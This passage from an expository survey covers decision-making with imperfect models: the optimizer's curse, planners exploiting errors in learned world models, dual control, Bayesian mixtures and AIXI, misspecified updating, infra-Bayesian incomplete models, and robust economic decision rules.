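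If all ten options are worth the same, the agent may be disappointed by the one it picks, but it loses nothing by picking it. Suppose there is also an eleventh option, which the agent knows is worth 1. The agent passes it up whenever one of the ten estimates is above 1, which happens about 82% of the time, and gets 0 instead. With one uncertain option instead of ten, it would make this mistake only 16% of the time. The individual estimates are no worse when there are ten, but the agent has more chances to be misled by one of them.

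The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. If three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the agent chooses the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average. (The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader noticed a mistake in their simulation.) Shared errors also do less harm. If an oil company compares several ways to develop one field, a wrong figure for the amount of oil affects all the estimates, so it has less influence on which plan looks best.

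Because of the optimizer's curse, a model's estimates can be right on average for every option and still be too high on average for the option the agent chooses. Testing the model on a fixed set of plans may not reveal this bias, because it appears only when the agent uses the model to choose.

Smith and Winkler recommend that agents combine each estimate with what they believed beforehand. Suppose an agent expects options of a certain kind to be worth 5, with a variance of 4. It estimates option A at 10 with an error variance of 1, and option B at 12 with an error variance of 12. With normal distributions, Bayes' rule moves A's estimate one fifth of the way towards 5, to 9, and B's three quarters of the way, to 6.75. The agent should therefore choose A, although B had the higher estimate. If the prior beliefs are right, the agent will not be disappointed on average. But, as Ben-Haim objects,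 somebody has to supply the prior probabilities and the probabilities of error.

### Planners that exploit learned models

A planner that uses a learned model may compare thousands of action sequences, so it has many chances to find one that scores better in the model than in reality. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens. In one of their tasks, Wall, an agent must reach a goal by passing through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and samples the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. It normally does this for 30 rounds. The researchers executed the current plan after every round on 148 problems.

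The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The planner found a working plan for 122 of the problems at some point, but its final plan failed on 64 of them. Whenever the researchers could compare a failed final plan with an earlier plan that worked, the failed plan had the lower predicted cost. They tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of these, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that the planner had already solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%.

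The failures on Wall were traced to the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicted only half the actual change in position for each action. Its error on ordinary test data looked normal, but the mistake led the planner to choose actions that were too large.

Tian and colleagues could repair this by changing either the model or the planner. Retraining the model on corrected positions raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 82%. With the original model, adding a check to the planner raised it to 76%. The check uses a small second network to infer which actions would lead from each predicted state to the next, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match. The check did not significantly help the six combinations with few such failures.

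In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to work out what share of failures the planner causes. They define a search error as a failure that another planner could avoid with the same model, cost function and computing budget. They count all other failures as model errors. Nobody can test every possible planner, but if one planner does better under the same conditions, at least some of the failures were search errors.

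Most of the models Yin and colleagues tested take actions in blocks of five. The usual planner varies each of the five actions independently, so the variations partly cancel out and it rarely tries a sustained movement in one direction. Their planner chooses one action per block and repeats it. They ran both planners on nine combinations of model and task, with 1,188 attempts each, and failures fell from 135 with the usual planner to 61 with theirs. By their definition, at least 55% of the original failures were therefore search errors, or at least 38% allowing for chance at the 95% confidence level.

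These results qualify Tian and colleagues' finding, because a better search can improve the outcome even when the model is imperfect. The test conditions also differed, because in most of Yin and colleagues' tests the agent could observe where its first plan had led and then plan again. Tian and colleagues found that on Wall, where the standard procedure also stops each search after ten rounds, the usual planner succeeded 88% of the time with a second plan.

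Yin and colleagues count a plan that the model overrates as a search error, because another planner might have avoided it. By this definition, some of the failures on Wall are search errors, since stopping after 11 rounds raises the success rate from 39% to 56% with the same model. But correcting the training data and keeping the same planner raises it further, which makes the failures look like modelling errors. If either repair would prevent a failure, it can't be attributed to the planner alone or the model alone.

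### Acting in order to learn

An agent's actions can also determine how accurate its model will be later. Suppose that in the uncertain gain example, x = 1 and *b* has a variance of 1 but a mean of 0, so the agent doesn't know which direction its actions will push the state. It acts twice, and after each action it receives a penalty equal to the square of the state. An agent that treats the mean as the true value of *b* sees no benefit in acting, so it leaves the state at 1 both times, for a total penalty of 2. If it instead makes a push of 0.01, it can calculate *b* from the result and then bring the state to exactly 0 at the second step (unless *b* is 0). This reduces the expected total penalty to 1.0001.

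The control theorist Alexander Feldbaum called this the dual effect, because an action influences both the state and what the agent can learn about it. Dual control is planning that takes both into account. Bar-Shalom and Tse distinguish two ways it differs from acting on the mean. Caution means avoiding actions with very uncertain results, as in the choice of −0.5 over −1. Probing means acting partly to get information.

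They simulated a similar two-step problem in which the state also drifts away from zero, measurements of the gain are noisy, and actions have a cost. When the mean gain was 0, the agent that acted on the mean did nothing at the first step, learned nothing, and had an average cost of 24.1. The best first action was 1.67, which reduced the average cost to 17.6. When they changed only the mean gain, to −0.5, caution mattered more than probing. Acting on the mean now gave a first action of 5.30 and an average cost of 17.2, while the best first action was 2.46, with an average cost of 12.5.

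Exact dual control is difficult to compute, because the agent has to consider every state of knowledge it might reach. *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (Åström and Helmersson, 1986) computes it numerically for a system like the one in the example. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) gives an explicit solution for linear systems with a single input, where an imagined opponent picks the unknown parameters and the disturbances. The optimal controller adds some randomness to its actions while it has too little data. Once it has enough, it stops experimenting and treats its estimates as certain, so it separates estimation from planning only in this later phase.

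An agent that knows the true value of *b* has no reason to be cautious or to probe, so problems with a fully known environment don't test either skill.

### Planning with every model at once

A Bayesian would say that all these agents make the same mistake, which is to plan with a single estimate when they should use everything they believe. The Bayesian agent considers a class of possible environments and gives each environment ν a weight w_ν, which is its prior probability of being the true one. It then plans with the mixture

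ξ = Σ w_ν ν.

The mixture is a probability distribution over what the agent will observe, so it can serve as an environment model. An agent that plans with it chooses −0.5 in the uncertain-gain example. If its prior is right, the agent avoids the optimizer's curse, because its value estimates already allow for error. It also probes when probing is worthwhile, because the mixture includes how its predictions will change as observations come in. This restores a formal separation between modelling and planning, in which all the agent's uncertainty goes into the mixture and planning consists of finding the policy with the highest expected value.

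Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* compares this agent with an informed agent that knows the true environment from the start. In the uncertain-gain example, the informed agent knows *b* and has no loss (as long as *b* isn't 0), while the Bayesian agent has an average loss of 0.5. The difference comes from not knowing *b*, and better planning could not remove it when the agent makes only a single choice.

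Hutter proves that the Bayesian agent's policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment in the class and better in at least one. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value under the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments. A policy that was never worse and sometimes better would have a higher average, but the agent's policy already has the highest average. This is a weak guarantee, because a policy that is uniquely best in one unlikely environment is Pareto-optimal however badly it does in the others.

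A stronger guarantee concerns the long run. Hutter calls a policy self-optimizing if its average reward approaches that of the informed agent in every environment in the class. If any policy is self-optimizing for a given class, the Bayesian agent's policy is too. But some classes have no self-optimizing policy. Suppose an agent has to go through one of two doors, which then locks behind it. In one environment the left door leads to a lifetime of reward and the right door to nothing, and in the other it is the reverse. Whichever door the agent picks, it is the wrong one in one of the two environments, and the agent can't go back.

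The guarantees also depend on the prior. For any policy, let Δ be its average shortfall relative to the informed agent, using the prior weights over the whole class. Hutter shows that the Bayesian agent's shortfall in an environment with weight *w* is at most Δ/*w*. If the agent gave the true environment a weight of one in a thousand, the bound is a thousand times Δ.

AIXI, Hutter's idealised general agent, applies this approach to the largest class he considers useful, roughly all environments a computer program could describe. Each environment gets a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that computes it, so simpler environments get more weight. AIXI plans with this mixture in place of the true environment. Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can compute these weights exactly. AIXI also cannot match the informed agent everywhere, because its class includes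 environments with locked doors.

Hutter's long-run result assumes that the true environment is in the class. Tian and colleagues' experiment suggests what can happen when it isn't. They used an ensemble of five models and penalised plans on which the models disagreed. This raised the success rate on Wall from 39% to 61%, while correcting the data raised it to 82%. The five models had presumably all learned from the same mislabelled positions, so the penalty couldn't detect an error they all shared.

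An agent that distrusts its whole set of models can instead plan for the possibility that they are wrong. Hansen and Sargent show in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* that, for problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, such an agent can still use Simon and Theil's two steps of forecasting and then planning. The planning step stays the same, but the agent forecasts from a model deliberately distorted to guard against harmful modelling errors. Which errors are harmful depends on the agent's goals, so its forecasts depend on those goals as well as on the environment.

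## Choosing when no available model is true

Hutter's long-run guarantee holds only if the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers, a condition called realizability. For a Bayesian agent, this means the true environment has a prior probability above zero. Realizability is weaker than the accuracy assumption, because the agent doesn't have to know which hypothesis is true. But an agent inside its environment may be unable to meet even this condition.

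Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent inside its environment is too small to hold an exact model of it. The model would have to include the agent in every detail, and that part alone would be as big as the agent. Alexei can store every video game he might be playing, but Emmy cannot store one exact description of her world. They add that Emmy might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions, which could fit in a small space, and still be unable to work out most of what follows from them. A Bayesian agent needs those consequences because it judges each hypothesis by the probability it assigns to the observations.

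More memory would not always help. Suppose a mapmaker has to draw the route of an unfinished road, and the builders will look at the map and then choose a different route. No map will be accurate. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that games can cause a similar problem. Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class, and each looks for a strategy that does well against that whole class. The strategy Bob finds may lie outside the class Alice assumed, and if he plays it, she faces an opponent she has ruled out.

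In theory, agents can get around this by consulting an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. It answers questions about programs that use the same device, and answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Agents with such an oracle can include each other among their hypotheses, but Demski and Garrabrant note that they also need unlimited processing power.

### Bayesian updating without a true hypothesis

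A Bayesian agent keeps one guarantee about its predictions even when all its hypotheses are false. If a hypothesis has prior weight *w*, the agent's mixture gives any series of observations at least *w* times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The agent's total prediction error, on the usual logarithmic measure, is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits more than the hypothesis's. For a weight of one in a thousand, this is about 10 bits over the agent's whole life. But this only limits the agent's error relative to its own hypotheses, which may all predict badly.

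Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that the beliefs of such an agent may never settle. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/4 and that it is 3/4, and starts by giving them equal weight. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three, and each tail divides them by three. If there have been *k* more heads than tails, the odds are therefore

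3ᵏ to 1.

A surplus of ten heads gives odds of 59,049 to 1 for a false hypothesis. After 100 tosses, there is about a 37% chance of a surplus of at least ten in either direction. After 10,000 tosses, a typical surplus is about 100, which gives odds above 10⁴⁷ to 1. But the surplus of a fair coin keeps returning to zero, and it eventually passes any limit in both directions. The agent therefore becomes almost certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, and keeps switching forever.

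While the agent is almost certain that the chance of heads is 3/4, it will pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, although the ticket is worth 50 cents. The guarantee still holds that the agent's total prediction error is never more than one bit worse than that of either hypothesis, but both hypotheses predict the coin badly.

Adding the true hypothesis solves the problem as long as the agent gives it a weight above zero, even if that weight is very small. Suppose the agent gives the fair-coin hypothesis a weight of one in a million. A run of 100 tosses with 50 heads multiplies the odds of this hypothesis against each rival by (4/3)⁵⁰, or about 1.8 million. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives a version of the example in which the fair coin is on the agent's list with a weight of zero, and the agent's beliefs swing as before.

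With other sets of false hypotheses, the agent settles. If it considers only the values 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, it becomes certain of 0.6, which fits a fair coin best. In simple cases, a modeller can solve the problem by filling in the gaps between hypotheses. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) points out that an agent with the hypotheses 0.2 and 0.8 settles if it also considers every value in between. But the paper also cites a classification problem with infinitely many hypotheses, where a Bayesian agent always puts most of its belief in a bad one, though not always the same one.

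An agent's actions can also keep its beliefs from settling, because those actions affect what it observes. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. The monopolist assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but considers only lines that are too flat. While it charges 2, the line that best fits its sales predicts that it would sell 10 units at the high price and earn 100, so it raises the price. Once it has charged 10 for long enough, the lines that fit best predict revenue between 54 and 60 at the low price, so it lowers the price again.

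The monopolist never stops switching between prices of 2 and 10. If the share of time it spends at each price converges, it charges 10 about 1/36 of the time, just often enough that the best-fitting line makes both prices look equally profitable. Economists call this a Berk–Nash equilibrium. In it, the monopolist earns only about 1.3 less per period than it would by always charging 2, so acting on a false model need not cost much.

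### Incomplete models

Kosoy, who objected to separating learning from deciding, suggests using incomplete models, hypotheses that constrain some features of the environment and leave the rest open. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of an endless series of bits. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is zero, with no restriction on the odd-numbered bits. If the even bits are all zero, this hypothesis is true, however complicated the odd bits are.

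A Bayesian agent that tries to express its ignorance by spreading probability over everything the odd bits might do still ends up with a single distribution, which gives definite probabilities for those bits. The odd bits might follow a pattern too complex for the agent to compute, in which case all its hypotheses would be false.

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed this idea into a framework called infra-Bayesianism, which they first presented in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Each hypothesis *h* is a set of probability distributions, one for each way of filling in what the hypothesis leaves open. (If the set contains two distributions, it also contains every mixture of them.) The agent gives each hypothesis a prior weight w_h and picks the policy π with the largest value of

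Σₕ w_h × min E_P(u | π),

where the minimum is over all distributions P in the set *h*. The agent assumes the worst within each hypothesis and averages across hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the minimum is the expected value that the policy guarantees if that hypothesis is true.

If every hypothesis is complete, each set contains one distribution, so there is nothing to minimise over and the formula becomes the ordinary Bayesian average over environments. Aryal and colleagues, who built the first working agent of this kind, checked this on four bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. When they gave their agent a single distribution, it made the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

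In the coin example, a single incomplete model could require only that the probability of heads is always between 1/4 and 3/4. This is true of a fair coin, so nothing makes the agent's beliefs swing. A ticket that pays a dollar on heads now has a guaranteed value of 25 cents, and so does a ticket that pays a dollar on tails. Both tickets together are worth exactly a dollar, because one of them must win. The agent will never pay 75 cents for a ticket worth 50 cents on average, but it will also turn down a single ticket at 40 cents, even though buying it would gain 10 cents on average.

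The framework can also handle predictors, such as the perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem. The hypothesis leaves the prediction open but assigns infinite utility to any outcome that would prove the prediction wrong, so the worst case is always one in which the prediction is right. One-boxing then guarantees $1,000,000 and two-boxing guarantees $1,000, so the agent one-boxes. Because the predictor is perfect, the agent never observes a wrong prediction, and the hypothesis is consistent with everything the agent sees.

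This method fails if the prediction concerns a situation that never arises. In the version with transparent boxes, the prediction is about what the agent would do on seeing the large box full. Even if the agent resolves to leave the small box in that situation, in the worst case the predictor expects it to take both boxes and leaves the large one empty. The agent then never sees the large box full, so nothing proves the prediction false, and the resolution guarantees no more than $1,000. Kosoy suggests assuming a small chance that the large box is full regardless, so that the prediction is sometimes tested, but considers this fix somewhat artificial.

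### Repeated blackmail

Incomplete models also change how an agent responds to the blackmail problem of Soares and Fallenstein. In this problem, a researcher asks the agent for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal costing $150 million and the agent will refuse. An EDT agent pays once the message has arrived, although agents that refuse lose far less on average. If the EDT agent chose a policy before any message arrived, it would compare those averages and refuse.

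In the discussion under Finnveden's essay, Kosoy considers a repeated version of this problem, with a termite infestation in place of the scandal. Using Soares and Fallenstein's figures, the agent might have two incomplete models:

- The fixed-rate model: a scandal happens in 0.4% of rounds whatever the agent does. The model leaves open when messages arrive.
- The payment model: no scandal ever happens in a round when the agent pays. The model leaves everything else open.

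Payment doesn't prevent scandals, but the payment model fits all the agent's observations, because the researcher never asks for money when there is a scandal if the agent will pay. The table shows the average result per round, in millions of dollars, that each policy guarantees under each model.

| | Always refuse | Pay when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate model | −0.6 | −100.6 |
| Payment model | −150 | −150 |

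Under the fixed-rate model, the worst case for an agent that pays is a message in every round. Under the payment model, the worst case is a scandal in every round and no messages. The agent then has no chance to pay, so its policy makes no difference. The payment model therefore doesn't affect the decision, and the agent refuses if it gives the fixed-rate model any weight.

Kosoy's wording of the fixed-rate model needs a small correction. In the original comment, the probability of an infestation is the same whether or not a message has arrived. An agent that always refuses would find this false, because it receives messages only when there is an infestation. The argument still works if the model fixes only the overall rate of infestation and leaves open how messages and infestations are related.

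The agent also has to update in the right way. Suppose it gives the fixed-rate model a weight of 0.2 and plans to refuse, and then a message arrives. If it discards every case without a message and keeps the same weights, the payment model now guarantees −100 for paying and −150 for refusing. Under the fixed-rate model, the worst case is that a message always means a scandal, so paying guarantees −250 and refusing −150. Paying is then worth

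0.2 × (−250) + 0.8 × (−100) = −130,

which is better than −150, so the agent abandons its plan and pays.

Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this. When an observation rules out some cases, the agent continues to count what those cases would have been worth. Under the payment model, the worst case is still the one in which no message arrived. The message therefore doesn't change how the agent ranks its policies, and the agent refuses as planned.

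### A working agent

Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on problems with a single repeated choice. In one, the agent chooses between two arms whose chances of paying out can change at every step. The chance is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per step. At worst, it falls 0.3 per step behind an agent that knows the better arm, while an agent that always pulls arm 1 can fall 0.5 behind.

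This is a weak test against Bayesian agents. The researchers gave the Bayesian agents priors that put all their probability on a single pair of chances, and they acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't learn anything in this problem either. It would keep pulling arm 2 even if arm 1 paid out more often for a long time, because its hypothesis allows arm 1 to get worse at any moment.

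In another problem, the agent can learn. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm is also a trap that occasionally makes the agent lose 1,000. The Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent has none and assumes the worst about whether the world is safe. The table gives the median regret at the end of a run for the infra-Bayesian agent and for a Bayesian agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value.

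| | Infra-Bayesian | Bayesian, correct prior | Bayesian, wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of worlds risky | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% of worlds risky | 39.6 | 0.4 | not reported |

The wrong prior gave risky worlds a probability of 1% when 99% of worlds were risky. With this prior, the Bayesian agent's catastrophe rate was 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent that explored by acting on randomly sampled hypotheses did about as badly, with a median regret of 595.2. But a Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one, so the worst-case rule helped only when the prior was badly wrong.

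In the mostly safe worlds, the same rule led to a high regret of 39.6, equivalent to 99 pulls of the worse arm at an average loss of 0.4 each. The agent evidently learned which arm gave rewards more often and then avoided it, in case it was a trap. In return, it had no catastrophes, while the Bayesian agent's catastrophe rate was 1.5%.

Under this rule, a disaster that the agent's hypotheses leave open doesn't affect its choice if it would be equally bad under every policy, as with the scandals in the payment model. The agent becomes too cautious when a possible disaster depends on its action and it has no probability for that disaster. Giving the agent a prior probability that the world was risky could have made it bolder, but it would then have been an ordinary Bayesian agent.

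Aryal and colleagues also supplied the form of the world model for each type of problem. For the bandits, the agent knew that it faced arms with certain possible chances of paying out, and had to learn at most which possibility was true. In Newcomb's problem, it had nothing to learn, and its accuracy threshold of 0.55 follows directly from the payoffs of 10 and 1. An agent that one-boxes with probability *p* against a predictor of accuracy α receives on average

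10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + 1 − p.

This increases with *p* if 10(2α − 1) is greater than 1, or α > 0.55. The agent was uncertain only about chance, so the worst-case rule made no difference. It one-boxed because it scored whole policies, knowing that the prediction depended on its policy. None of these experiments shows how the agent would do if all its hypotheses were false.

### Learning an incomplete model

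Kosoy and Pathak prove that in some larger problems, an agent can efficiently learn which incomplete model is true. At each step, the agent chooses an action and an opponent chooses any distribution of outcomes that the true model allows. Under the true model, the average outcome of each action must satisfy linear equations that the agent doesn't know.

Their learner keeps a region that represents which average outcomes seem possible for each action. It chooses an action that does well even if the outcomes are bad, with a penalty on outcomes far outside the region. It repeats this action until the average outcome is clearly outside the region, and then enlarges the region to include it. It has to enlarge the region only about log T times over T steps. It never has to learn about outcomes that the true model allows but the opponent never uses.

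The learner's total regret grows roughly as the square root of T, so its average regret approaches zero. But Kosoy and Pathak measure regret against the best result that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true incomplete model. By this measure, the agent that always pulls arm 2 in the problem with changing chances has no regret, because it gets at least the guaranteed 0.4. By Aryal and colleagues' measure, it can lose 0.3 at every step. A learner can therefore do well by Kosoy and Pathak's measure and still miss large gains, if the true model leaves much unspecified.

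The efficient method also requires the possible actions and the possible outcomes to each form a geometric ball. If the outcomes instead form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent), the problem becomes NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. In this case and several others, even an agent that already knows the true model has difficulty computing the best action. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where planning is easy but learning is still hard.

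*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) describes a simpler kind of incomplete model, which recommends one action in each situation and makes a prediction only about that action. An agent can use such a model to get a guaranteed result without knowing what the other actions would do.

### Models with a margin for error

Economists have developed other rules for agents that distrust their models. Hansen and Sargent's agent plans with a deliberately distorted forecast. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions Under Model Misspecification*, start from a set of "structured" models, each of which has a substantive theory behind it. The agent regards all of them as approximations, so it also considers other distributions, with a penalty for their distance from the nearest structured model. It scores an action *a* by the lowest value of

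E_p(u | a) + c(p)

over all distributions *p*, where c(p) is the penalty. The penalty is zero for the structured models and positive for everything else.

For example, suppose the only structured model gives an action a 0.6 chance of paying 1, and the penalty for a different chance *p* is 5(p − 0.6)². The action's score is the lowest possible sum of p and the penalty, which is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, at p = 0.5. If the penalty is only (p − 0.6)², the lowest sum is at p = 0.1, and the score falls to 0.35. An agent who could take a certain 0.5 instead would choose the risky action under the larger penalty but the certain payment under the smaller one. As the penalty grows, the score approaches 0.6, and the agent comes closer to treating the model as exact.

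*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) calls the extra distributions a "protective belt" around the structured models. It also separates an agent's uncertainty about which structured model is right from its fear that none of them is, so an agent can be cautious about one and not the other. The worst-case bandit agent can't represent this fear, because it treats everything inside its set as equally possible and ignores everything outside.

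The penalty lets the agent allow for a true distribution that nobody has listed, but someone has to choose the penalty's size and shape. If it is too large, the agent ignores errors that matter. If it is too small, the agent allows for too many kinds of error, which Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* may leave little of value to say about the decision.

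### How much accuracy the agent still needs

Incomplete models involve the same trade-off. The hypothesis that anything can happen is certainly true, but every policy has the same worst case under it, so it gives no reason to choose one over another. A hypothesis has to rule something out to be useful, and it may then be false. If an agent believes that the probability of heads is either between 0.1 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 0.9, both of its hypotheses are false for a fair coin, and their guarantees fail as the Bayesian guarantee does in Berk's example.

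Kosoy and Pathak therefore assume that one of the agent's incomplete models is true. In the *AXRP* interview, Kosoy also claims that the agent will do well in repeated problems with predictors only if its prior includes the relevant hypothesis. This accuracy assumption is weaker than the one Everitt and colleagues make, because an incomplete model can leave out whatever the agent cannot describe. But someone still has to choose hypotheses that are true and that constrain the features a good decision depends on.

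Infra-Bayesian agents also make it harder to separate modelling from planning. A Bayesian agent can update its beliefs without considering what it wants, but an infra-Bayesian agent has to record the value of the cases that an observation rules out. That value depends on its utilities and on what it would have done in those cases. Two infra-Bayesian agents with the same hypotheses and observations can therefore end up with different beliefs if they want different things.
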